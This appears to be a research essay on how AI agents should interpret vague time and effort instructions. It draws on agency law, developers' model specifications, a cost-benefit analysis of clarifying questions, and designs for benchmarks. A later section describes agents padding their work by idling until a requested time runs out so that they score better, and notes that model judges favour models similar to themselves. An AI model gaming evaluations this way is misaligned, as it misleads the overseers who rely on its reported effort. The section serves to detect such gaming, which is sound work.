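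Three further sections set out duties that bear on vague instructions:

- Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more from an agent who claims special skill. This is an outward-facing benchmark, like the ones some courts use for efforts clauses.
- Section 8.09 requires the agent to stay within its authority and obey lawful instructions. LawShelf's *Business Law The Principal Agent Relationship* gives the example of an agent who is to make five particular phone calls and only those five.
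- Section 8.11 requires reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows or should know the principal would want, unless doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else.

An agent who acts on a reasonable reading of an unclear order can be protected even if the principal meant something else. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter. The agents shipped about 400 tons, all they could get within the price limit, and the merchant refused it. The House of Lords found for the agents because the order had two possible meanings and they had acted on one in good faith.

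A century later, in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the English Court of Appeal added the condition that the agent must have acted reasonably in relying on its own interpretation. If the ambiguity is obvious and time permits, the agent may need to check with the principal first, especially now that communication is easy. Agents in Mauritius in the 1860s would have waited weeks for a reply from Liverpool, but an AI agent can send the manager a message in a second.

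This condition can't require an agent to ask about every doubt it notices. "Don't spend too long" is always obviously vague, and a manager who has to define it every time might as well have set a number. Whether it was reasonable to act without asking depends on the stakes and on how easily the agent could have asked. An assistant who spends forty minutes on the supplier enquiry without checking has probably done nothing wrong, but one who pays $500 for shipping data would have a much weaker defence.

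### Who answers when the agent is software

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe these duties or pay damages for breaking them. The Restatement's official commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

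That outcome fits Dalley's argument in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law exists to let people act through agents while ensuring that they don't escape the consequences of that choice. Dalley is writing about human agents, but the reasoning seems at least as strong for software, which has no assets of its own. If the manager's AI agent misreads "find out" as "buy", the rival firm will seek payment from the manager's company.

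It is less clear whether the manager's company or the agent's supplier bears the loss. Their contract will often decide this. If it doesn't, the manager's company might have to show that the supplier was negligent or the product was defective. *Ireland v Livingston* would then be only an analogy, because the court would be judging how people designed, configured or used the software.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law can still apply objective standards to what such programs do. They think the people who design, deploy and use the programs are responsible and should not escape liability just because a program has no intentions. Section 2.02 suits this approach because a court could ask whether "an hour" was a reasonable reading of the manager's words without deciding whether the software believed anything.

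Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI systems that make decisions at great speed and scale, in ways people can't interpret. A human assistant may check before spending money for fear of being fired or sued, but whether an AI agent checks depends mostly on its training, harness and instructions.

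### What developers want from their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, but these aren't evidence of what the models do. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow it. Anthropic likewise warns that its model Claude might not always live up to its constitution, which sets out the company's intentions for Claude.

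OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must increasingly "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend. But OpenAI also limits how far a model should act on its own assumptions about what the user wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. A model may point out that a user could regret a choice, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

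The model should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the Spec's example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. That is an easy case, since changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have similarly obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Whether to spend another twenty minutes on a supplier enquiry is a difficult case, because either choice could be right.

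According to KIberblick, a model following the new Spec should also not save a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user asks for that, and an inferred preference should never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. So if the manager once asked for a five-minute answer during a crisis, the agent should not hold every later enquiry to five minutes. The agent can still learn from how the manager usually reacts, provided that it treats the pattern as evidence and follows the manager's current request if the two conflict.

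OpenAI's previous *Model Spec* (2025) was unusually specific about time and money. It called for an agreed "scope of autonomy" that covered which sub-goals the model could pursue, how much time and money it could use, and when it had to pause for approval. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form with fields for a latest time and a maximum cost. Every scope also needed a shutdown timer. When it ran out, the model had to stop until the user confirmed a new scope.

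In one example, a user asks the model to plan and book a business trip to London. The instruction is open-ended, so before booking, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations, then waits for the user to agree. Asking for agreement makes sense for a trip costing thousands of dollars, but it would be tiresome for a question about one delivery date.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. It warned that a scope requiring constant confirmation could teach users to approve everything without reading it. It also treated the time and money users spend on generating tokens as a side effect, to be kept in proportion to the task.

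Mowshowitz finds the 2026 version broadly similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. But OpenAI moved the guidance on side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded that guidance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) had described caution about side effects as something to balance against "completing the task quickly and effectively".

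Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on general judgment. It tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for a smoother essay probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also consider the purpose behind a request and the standards the user would take for granted. It should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and avoid assuming too much about what the user wants. Anthropic also says that failing to help is never automatically safe, which counts against asking merely to avoid blame.

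Both companies' guidance leaves the agent to judge, partly by calculation, when a doubt is serious enough to justify a question. Neither specifies how many minutes "don't spend too long" allows, and a general document could hardly do so.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected loss that an answer would prevent is greater than the cost of interrupting. As an invented example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager wants a quick check and a 40% chance of wanting a thorough one. Doing too little would cost the manager $50, perhaps because the company relies on a wrong date. Doing too much would cost $20 in delay and fees.

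A quick check would be too little 40% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.4 × $50 = $20. A thorough check would be too much 60% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.6 × $20 = $12. An agent that doesn't ask should therefore do the thorough check, even though the manager probably wants a quick one. Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than $12, because a reliable answer would eliminate the remaining $12 expected loss.

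More generally, let p be the chance that the manager wants a thorough check, U the cost of doing too little and O the cost of doing too much. The most that a question can be worth is the smaller of the two expected losses:

value of asking = min(p × U, (1 − p) × O)

| Chance that the manager wants a thorough check | Expected loss from a quick check | Expected loss from a thorough check | Most that a question is worth |
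|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $18 | $5 |
| 29% | $14.30 | $14.30 | $14.30 |
| 40% | $20 | $12 | $12 |
| 50% | $25 | $10 | $10 |
| 80% | $40 | $4 | $4 |

Questions are most valuable when the two actions look equally bad, which here happens at about 29%. Uncertainty about what the manager wants is greatest at 50%, so an agent that asks only when it is evenly torn will miss some of the best moments to ask. A question can also be pointless when the stakes are low, however uncertain the agent is. If doing too little cost $5 and doing too much cost $2, a question at 40% would be worth only $1.20.

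Asking takes the manager's attention and can delay the work while the agent waits. If the manager is in a two-hour meeting and each minute of delay costs 50 cents, stopping to wait would cost $60, far more than the question is worth. But the agent rarely needs to stop. It would open the order record first under either reading, so it can send the question and do that work while it waits for a reply.

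A question is worth less if the manager may not answer it in time. If the manager does so in three-quarters of cases, and the agent otherwise does a thorough check, the question is worth 0.75 × $12 = $9. An answer that also applies to future tasks is worth more. If the manager sends ten similar enquiries a year, one answer covering all of them could save up to $120. To get such an answer, the agent should ask about routine enquiries in general, since an answer about today's enquiry may not hold next month.

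The rule also depends on the agent's probabilities being roughly right. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the manager wants a quick check, but the evidence supports only 60%. It calculates an expected loss of $2.50, decides against a $5 question and does the quick check, although the true expected loss is $20. A developer could make an agent ask too seldom in this way by treating the narrow spread of a model's answers as a measure of certainty.

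### Whether agents ask at the right moments

Nobody appears to have tested whether agents ask at the right moments what phrases such as "promptly" or "don't spend too long" mean. In the closest experiments, the instructions omit a fact that the agent needs.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on descriptions of real software faults from which details had been removed. The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the full descriptions. Being able to ask improved their success by up to 74% compared with working from the incomplete descriptions alone. But the models had difficulty telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, so they didn't reliably recognise when they needed to ask.

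Choosing the right question is a separate skill. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models reasoning problems that each lacked one necessary fact, along with a list of possible questions. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often picked the wrong question even for problems they could solve with all the facts. On the planning problems, they tended not to choose "not sure" when it was available. An agent in the supplier task could make a similar mistake by asking which carrier the supplier uses when it needs to know how soon the manager must decide.

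These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The experiments also make asking look more useful than it would be for a vague time limit. A question about a software fault has a definite answer, which the simulated user always knows, but the manager may not have decided how much time the enquiry should take.

Agents do ask for clarification in ordinary use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These counts don't show whether it asked at the right times. Some of its questions may not have been worth the interruption, and users may not notice when an agent should have asked but didn't.

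### Cheaper options than a question

The agent can often get much of the benefit of asking a question by stating its assumption, which the manager doesn't have to answer. It could write at the start, "I'll spend up to an hour on this unless you'd like only a quick check," and begin at once. In OpenAI's London example, the model instead waits for a yes.

Suppose the manager has an even chance of reading this message and correcting a wrong assumption before the agent wastes any work, and that reading it costs $1 of attention. The expected loss from a thorough check falls from $12 to $6, and reading the message brings the total to $7. Stating the assumption is then better than asking only if a question costs more than $7. Stating the assumption works poorly when the manager is away, or when the agent would finish before anyone could object.

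Partial reports can do better still, because the manager can ask for more work but can't get back time the agent has already spent. Suppose the agent does a quick check, reports the estimated date after five minutes and offers to continue. If the manager wanted a thorough check, the short delay might cost $10 instead of $50. The expected loss is 0.4 × $10 = $4, or $5 with a dollar for reading the report, so a quick check is now a better starting point than a thorough one.

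This depends on the manager seeing the report in time to act on it. If the sales office closes at noon and the manager doesn't look until two, the cost of doing too little goes back to $50. The agent can reduce that risk by emailing the sales office before reporting to the manager. The email takes seconds, and the office can reply whether or not the manager asks for more.

When the agent stops, it should also say why. It might have confirmed the date, reached its time limit, run out of useful sources, or decided that further work wasn't worthwhile. Each reason calls for a different response from the manager, who can't tell which applies from "The part should arrive on the 18th" alone. A better message would be, "The order record gives the 18th, but the supplier hasn't confirmed it. I stopped after 20 minutes because you asked me not to spend long, and a call to the carrier might settle it."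 A human agent's duty to pass on relevant facts would also support this practice.

Poor timekeeping also does more harm once an agent has stated a limit, because the manager may plan around its promise to stop after 20 minutes. The harness should therefore give the agent the elapsed time and, if the limit matters, enforce it.

An agent should ask before taking an action that it can't easily undo and that the manager hasn't authorised, even if it could clearly explain its assumption afterwards.

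## How to test whether an agent's reading is sensible

When an agent states its assumption, the manager learns what it chose, but not whether most people would have chosen something similar. To find that out, a tester has to compare the agent's behaviour with human judgments. Most of what this test needs already exists. Patel and colleagues collected the amounts that people consider reasonable, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed agents on real tasks.

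Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, came closest to combining the two. In their test, TicToc, a user asks again about something the agent has already looked up, such as a share price. Each conversation has three versions, with different amounts of time before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should look the information up again or answer from what it already had. No model reached 65% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

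TicToc covers how quickly information goes out of date, not how long an agent should work. A test of how agents interpret "promptly" or "don't spend too long" is only a proposal, and so are two of the measures it needs: the share of people who would accept a run, and the agent's sensitivity to context.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

The tester has to decide whether to compare the agent's reading with that of its own user, typical users or professionals in the field, and this choice can determine the result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one language model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

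The crowdworkers agreed fairly well with one another, so they were not answering at random. But their ratings, which were meant to compare the systems that wrote the summaries, varied mainly with the news article and hardly at all with the system. Narayanan can't tell why the experts and crowdworkers differed, partly because the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, saw one another's scores before rating a second time.

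A panel can give consistent answers and still be unsuitable for the test. For example, if it gives the same time limit for every task, its answers can't show whether an agent adapts to the task. A small pilot survey would reveal this before anyone pays for agent runs.

When an agent works for one manager, that manager's judgment should count most. For a product with many users, it is better to ask a sample of people who delegate such tasks. They should answer as the person giving the instruction, because people who receive instructions tend to overestimate urgency. Professionals are the better guide when a task needs work that an outsider wouldn't think of, such as checking a venue's fire certificate.

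Professionals may also be unusually patient. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams with deployed agents most commonly limited delays to minutes, followed by seconds, and that 17% had set no limit. Some interviewees were happy with five minutes because a colleague would take more than ten times as long. A user who has never given the task to a colleague might not be happy to wait five minutes. If a tester surveys more than one group, it is safer to report each group's results separately than to pool them.

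### Collecting acceptable ranges

Most surveys of reasonable amounts ask for one number. Someone who would accept anything from 5 to 20 minutes has to pick one, and the tester can't tell a firm view from an arbitrary choice. A similar problem arises when people rate toxic comments. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares asking people for a single answer with asking for every answer they consider reasonable. Methods that relied on single answers could lead a tester to choose an automated rater that performed 34% worse than the best one.

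People seem able to give ranges. In *Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020), survey participants drew an ellipse along a scale, and its width showed the range of their answer. The widths changed sensibly when the researchers changed the questions. For time terms, each person could mark the shortest and longest acceptable times, then the time they think best. A separate question should cover cost, because someone may not mind waiting an hour but object to paying $30.

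The survey costs much less than the agent runs. Patel and colleagues paid 500 participants about $12.57 an hour to answer 25 questions, which took under seven minutes on average. That comes to roughly $700 before the recruiting platform's fees. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put the cost of their agent runs at about $93,000 at list prices, though many of their tasks were much longer than booking a hotel.

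### Running the agent

The agent should do each task under three instructions: one with the vague term, one with no time instruction, and one with an explicit number taken from the survey. The run with no time instruction shows what the agent does by default, and the run with the number shows whether it can keep to a stated limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko have already run agents with explicit times and with none, so their design lacks only the vague term. Tabach also used exact numbers as a check. The model reproduced them perfectly, so a fault in the tool could not explain why "slightly" and "somewhat" had the same effect.

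Each combination needs several runs, since an agent may take 12 minutes one day and 20 the next. Tabach used 30 runs per combination, which is practical for a single tool call but probably not for an hour of research.

For every run, the tester should record:

- the start delay, because an agent that leaves a request in a queue for 40 minutes and then finishes in five has worked fast without being prompt
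- the running time, measured by a clock that the agent can't alter
- the number of steps and tokens, and the cost
- the quality of the result
- what the agent said about why it stopped

Human raters should judge the quality of a run separately from its timing, without knowing how long it took. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people similarly labelled 120 agent runs on several separate questions without seeing any automated scores. They still found it hard to agree on whether an agent had complied with a written policy, and had to meet to settle what the question meant. Raters will probably find it even harder to agree on whether an agent did "enough" work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends several raters for subjective questions like this, ideally people who don't know what result the researchers expect.

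### Measuring the hotel and venue runs

Suppose that the manager asks an agent to choose a hotel for a one-night visit and, on another day, a venue for a conference. Both times the manager adds, "Don't spend too long on it." Five people have said how many minutes they would accept and which time they think best. (All the figures are invented, and a real survey would need far more people.)

| Person | Hotel, acceptable | Hotel, best | Venue, acceptable | Venue, best |
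|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–8 | 5 | 10–40 | 20 |
| B | 5–15 | 10 | 30–120 | 60 |
| C | 5–20 | 10 | 40–160 | 80 |
| D | 8–20 | 12 | 60–180 | 90 |
| E | 10–30 | 20 | 60–240 | 120 |

The median best time is 10 minutes for the hotel and 80 for the venue. The agent takes 12 minutes and 15 minutes.

The first measure is the share of people whose range includes the agent's time. Four of the five people (80%) would accept 12 minutes for the hotel, but only A (20%) would accept 15 minutes for the venue. No time would satisfy all five people on either task, so the best possible score for both is 80%.

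The second measure is the deviation factor, which uses the median best time as the target. It is 12/10 = 1.2 for the hotel and 80/15 = 5.3 for the venue. The hotel run looks fine, but the venue run is far too short.

Context sensitivity compares how much the agent's time changes between two tasks with how much people's best time changes:

context sensitivity = ln(t₂/t₁) / ln(m₂/m₁)

Here *t* is the agent's running time and *m* is the median best time, so the result is ln(15/12) / ln(80/10), or about 0.11, where 1 is ideal. People would spend eight times as long on the venue as on the hotel, but the agent spent only 1.25 times as long. This also casts doubt on the hotel result, because an agent that spends about 15 minutes on everything will look sensible whenever 15 minutes happens to be right.

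The measure is like the slope that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko calculated, but it uses people's preferred time instead of the requested time. Either can be perfect even if every run is too long, so the tester also needs the deviation factor. With more than two tasks, the tester can fit a line to the logarithms of all the times and use its slope as the measure.

The runs with other instructions help to explain the result:

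| Instruction | Hotel | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't spend too long on it" | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| No time instruction | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| "Spend about 10 minutes" or "Spend about 80 minutes" | 10 minutes | 74 minutes |

This agent came close to both numbers it was given, so it can keep time. The vague phrase hardly changed what it did, so the problem is how it chooses an amount when the wording is vague. If it had also stopped after 15 minutes when told to spend 80, its timekeeping would need to be fixed first.

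A deviation factor of 5.3 doesn't prove that the agent did badly. "Don't spend too long" sets a maximum, and 15 minutes is within everyone's maximum. C may have set a minimum of 40 minutes by imagining how long a person would need. To check, the tester can compare the venue chosen in 15 minutes with the one chosen in 74. If graders think the two are equally good, the agent was right to stop early and the survey overestimated how much work the task needed. If the faster run missed that the hall has no step-free access, the agent stopped too soon.

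### Changing one fact at a time

A hotel and a conference venue differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which facts the agent responds to. Pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact can, as TicToc's versions do for elapsed time. These are some possible pairs for the venue:

| What changes | One version | Other version | Likely effect on people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Free cancellation | A $20,000 deposit that the company can't get back | More work |
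| Deadline | The venue will hold the date for a week | The venue will hold the date until 3 p.m. | Shorter delay |
| Who is waiting | The manager is in a two-hour meeting | The manager has a client on the phone | Shorter delay |
| Nothing relevant | A conference for dentists | A conference for accountants | None |

The last column is a guess that the survey has to replace with real answers. Different people should probably see the two versions, because someone who sees both will notice the changed fact and may give it too much weight. The size of the change matters as well as its direction, since models have been better at recognising which facts count than at judging how much they count.

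The context-sensitivity formula is unreliable when people's answers barely change. If people's best times were 10 and 11 minutes, an agent that took 12 and 15 would score 2.3, even though the extra three minutes might be due to chance. For irrelevant facts, it is better to check that the agent's two times are about the same.

Paraphrase checks keep the facts of the task the same and change the wording. "Don't spend too long on it", "Keep it fairly quick" and "Don't take ages over this" should lead to similar running times if a survey confirms that people give them similar time ranges. "Promptly" mainly limits the wait rather than the work, so an agent that treats it differently from the other three could well be right. The tester can also move the phrase from the end of the request to the beginning, which shouldn't matter to a careful reader.

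### Why one average is not enough

The agent's average acceptance over the two tasks is 50%. Another agent that satisfied half the people on each task would have the same average but need different corrections. Tabach's overall figures also didn't show how much the vague word mattered when the starting share was low.

Averaging people's answers can be just as misleading. Suppose half the people would accept 10 to 30 minutes for the venue, because they want a quick shortlist, and the other half would accept one to four hours. An agent that took 45 minutes would fall between the two ranges and satisfy nobody.

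Cheng and colleagues left out every sample on which people were unsure or divided, which removed 2,576 of their 5,592 samples (46%). This gave them clear answers to score against, but a test of vague terms would lose many of its most useful cases this way. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) instead scores the items people agree on separately from those they dispute. On a disputed task, the tester could give less weight to the agent's exact time and check whether it asked for clarification or stated its assumption.

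Reproducing the whole spread of human answers is a poor goal for an agent that does one task for one manager, though it makes sense for a model that stands in for survey participants. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as one of three separate goals for a model. The other two are to represent the range of views that people hold and to follow one particular view when someone specifies it.

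The five people in the example show why. If the agent picked one of their best times for the venue at random, its choices over many runs would match the distribution of their answers. But a fifth of the time it would spend only 20 minutes, which only A would accept, and on average 68% of the five would accept its choice. If it always spent 80 minutes, 80% would accept. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a similar objection: if 10% of people think the Earth is flat, a model that copies the population will confidently say so in about 10% of its conversations.

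Following a specified view is more useful here and easy to test. The tester can add that this manager usually wants several options compared in detail, then check whether the agent moves towards the times D and E prefer.

### Serving speed and real waiting

The same agent can take longer on a busy afternoon than at night, or with one provider than with another. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated 35 of Fable's runs on short questions through a different service, and Fable's deviation factor fell from 3.78 to 2.95, although speed may not have been the only difference. A tester should use one provider and alternate the three instructions, so that a slow hour affects them all. Counting steps and tokens helps the tester tell whether the agent did more work or the computers were slower. The minutes still matter because they are what the manager experiences.

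Survey answers are also only predictions of how people would react to a delay. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Across 324,029 conversations, visitors did not detectably favor faster or slower answers in their votes, but each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made them about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

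These visitors were waiting for a chatbot's reply, whereas a manager can do other work while an agent looks for a venue, so the size of the effect may be different for agents. To check the survey directly, a smaller group could give an agent real tasks and press a button when they would rather have whatever it has found so far. If they press it after 25 minutes on a task for which the survey estimate was 80 minutes, the survey probably overestimates how long people will wait.

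### Model judges and padding

Testers often use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. A judge that misreads an instruction the same way the agent does will approve of the result. If both treat 15 minutes as plenty of time to choose a venue, the judge will give the 15-minute run a good mark. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions with known answers, judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

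Using several judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same errors and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The ten main judges had a correlation of about 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

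People should therefore supply the acceptable ranges, and elapsed time can be measured without a model judge. Model judges are more useful for sorting through long transcripts, as long as people check a sample for each pairing of judge and agent.

Unnecessary work can fool people as well as models. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each answer. Those with the 2-second wait rated the answers as less thoughtful, and many participants took a longer delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. In Chen and colleagues' study, the same stored answers won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched the text appear gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant versions more superficial. A grader who watches an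 agent work for an hour may similarly rate the result higher because it took that long.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes testing model judges by adding redundant steps to a good transcript and seeing whether the judge prefers the longer version. KC has not reported results for agents. When the check was run on ordinary text, a small model preferred the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. The same check would work on human graders.

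Padding becomes a bigger risk if developers use the test scores to improve their agents. The venue agent could raise its acceptance from 20% to 80% by finishing after 15 minutes and then sleeping for another 65. Some agents already sleep until a requested time is up. To catch this, the tester can check whether the result changed, or a necessary job ran, in the last fifth of the run, which is Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's method. An agent that only waited should get no credit for the extra time.

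## How to guide and train agents toward sensible readings

If a test shows that an agent spends 15 minutes on everything, its developer can give it more information, rewrite its instructions or retrain the model. Giving it more information takes the fewest resources and works with almost any model, while training needs data, computing power and access to the model itself. No published work seems to have used any of these methods to make agents interpret "promptly" or "don't spend too long" as people do, so the evidence comes from related problems, such as limits on searches, tokens and seconds.

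### Clocks, budgets and defaults

A harness can show an agent how much of its budget it has used. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent had a maximum number of searches and page visits. Their Budget Tracker began with brief advice on how to act when the budget was high or low. After every tool result, it added the number of calls used and left.

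With 100 calls allowed per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and test. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the tests under different limits:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
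| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

The agent without a tracker used only about 14 of its 100 searches, usually because it thought it had found the answer or was stuck. With a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker did slightly more work than the one without. So the tracker mainly helped the agent use its allowance well, and its message ended by telling the agent to make the best use of its resources. This approach suits an instruction like "be thorough". For "don't spend too long", the harness should also include a note that the number is a ceiling and the agent can stop early.

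The same researchers built a fuller system, BATS, which also keeps a plan and checks each proposed answer before deciding whether to continue with the same approach or try another. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on this test to 24.6%. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass its own check reached 18.7%, so about six points came from using the leftover budget on new attempts. New attempts would not help with a supplier enquiry that the sales office has already answered.

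Liu and colleagues counted calls rather than minutes, so the agent also needs a clock. But showing it the elapsed time may not be enough. When Cheng and colleagues told models how much time had passed since the previous message, most did no better than with plain timestamps, and a few improved by up to four percentage points. A harness should therefore state what the time means for the task, as in "40 of 60 minutes used, and the sales office closes in 25 minutes."

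The manager can also supply a default, such as "For supplier enquiries, 'promptly' means a first report within 30 minutes unless I say otherwise." The manager should state which tasks the default covers, since agents sometimes apply stored preferences where they don't belong.

### Rewriting the instruction

Setting a default like this is a small act of rule-making, which researchers have tried to automate. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked several language models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

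They measured inconsistent readings with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every judge agrees and highest when the judges are evenly split. For a yes-or-no question,

disagreement = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where *p* is the share of judges who think the reply complies. With 12 judges, a unanimous verdict scores 0, an 11–1 split scores 0.41 and a 6–6 split scores 1.

Five models from different families or generations often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. A company that changes the model behind its agent may therefore change what an instruction means in practice, even if the wording stays the same.

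He et al. first tried to reduce disagreement by telling the models how to read a rule. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on principles that judges use for statutes. For example, one tells the model to read the rule narrowly and stick to its text, and another tells it to read the rule broadly in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, models given no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most. But no strategy suited every rule. Many helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with a rule about desiring humanity's benefit.

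The researchers also rewrote the rules. In the simpler of two methods, a model read three conversations that had divided the judges, then proposed ten new versions of the rule. The researchers kept the version with the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement became very small. The other method used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is trained to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. A rewrite scored well if it reduced disagreement and changed few characters of the original.

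The rewrites cut disagreement sharply. Disagreement was 0.41 for a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" and 0.03 for a version about prioritizing actions that reduce global risks and harm. It fell from 0.27 to 0.03 when a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty became a rule not to "promote or condone" them.

Most of the seven people who checked these rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. But a reply containing only a soup recipe clearly satisfies the second version of the torture rule and arguably not the first, so some of the new agreement may come from the rewritten rules being easier to satisfy. The 12 "judges" in this experiment were one model using 12 strategies, so people might still disagree. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

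This is a serious problem for "promptly", because the easiest way to end disagreement is to pick a number. Suppose the manager has a customer on the phone and the agent answers after 50 minutes. In this invented example, 12 judges decide whether the agent complied:

| Instruction | Judges who say it complied | Disagreement | Does the verdict suit the manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Report promptly." | 6 of 12 | 1 | Unclear |
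| "Report within 60 minutes." | 12 of 12 | 0 | No, because the customer hung up long ago |
| "Report within 60 minutes, or within 5 if someone is on the phone." | 0 of 12 | 0 | Yes |

The disagreement score doesn't distinguish between the last two instructions. An automated rewriter for time terms would also need data on how many people accept the delays each version allows, and test cases with different stakes. Without those cases, nothing would lead it to include the exception.

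No list of exceptions will cover every case, so the manager should keep the general standard alongside the numbers. The instruction might read, "Report promptly. That normally means within an hour, or within five minutes if someone is on the phone. Report sooner if you learn anything that could change what I order, and explain any longer delay." The hour is then a presumption, like the 48 hours in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin*.

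### Training on human judgments

TicToc, the test of when agents should look information up again, is also the closest worked example of training them on human judgments about time. Cheng and colleagues wrote example conversations for 76 scenarios, had GPT-4o generate more, and removed unsuitable ones with the help of another model and human reviewers. That left 1,864 conversations, or 5,592 cases with three versions of each. The time gap before the user's last question depends on the version and on how quickly the information changes:

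| Information changes | Scenarios | Example | Typical short gap | Typical medium gap | Typical long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 29 | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | 25 | Hotel availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | 22 | Share prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Students and paid online workers scored what the agent should do in each case, from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (definitely look it up again), with 1 and 2 for leaning one way or the other. The researchers rejected surveys in which someone repeatedly wanted a new look-up after a short gap but not after a longer one. A survey about "promptly" could use a similar check, since nobody should accept a two-hour delay but reject a one-hour delay for the same request. Collecting at least five votes per case cost about $1,800 in total.

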